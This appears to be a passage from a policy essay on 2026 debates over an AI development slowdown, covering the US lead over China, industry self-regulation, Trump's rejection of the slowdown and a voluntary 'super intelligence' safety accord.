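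This would reduce the American lead far more than the laws Alexander studied. Three waits of 75 days add up to 225 days, slightly more than a seven-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models during each wait, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy. Even so, Amodei's claim that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown is an assumption, and it depends heavily on how China reacts.

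Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown could protect its position, though the support of Altman and Musk suggests that its main competitors did not expect that. Smaller companies have more reason to worry, since rules that established companies help write often favour those companies over newcomers.

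Trump rejected the September proposal within days. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he saw AI leadership as a contest with China that called for as little regulation as possible. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. Trump's rejection is stronger evidence than any company's lobbying that rivalry weakens support for regulation, because the president gave rivalry as a reason. It may not be his only reason, since his administration also opposes regulation in industries where China is no threat.

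On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House thus refused to slow American companies in the same month that it agreed to discuss AI's dangers with China.

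According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Amodei's November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, and Sacks dismissed them as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Most of the plan had yet to be carried out in early December. Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, but it could end the arrangement.
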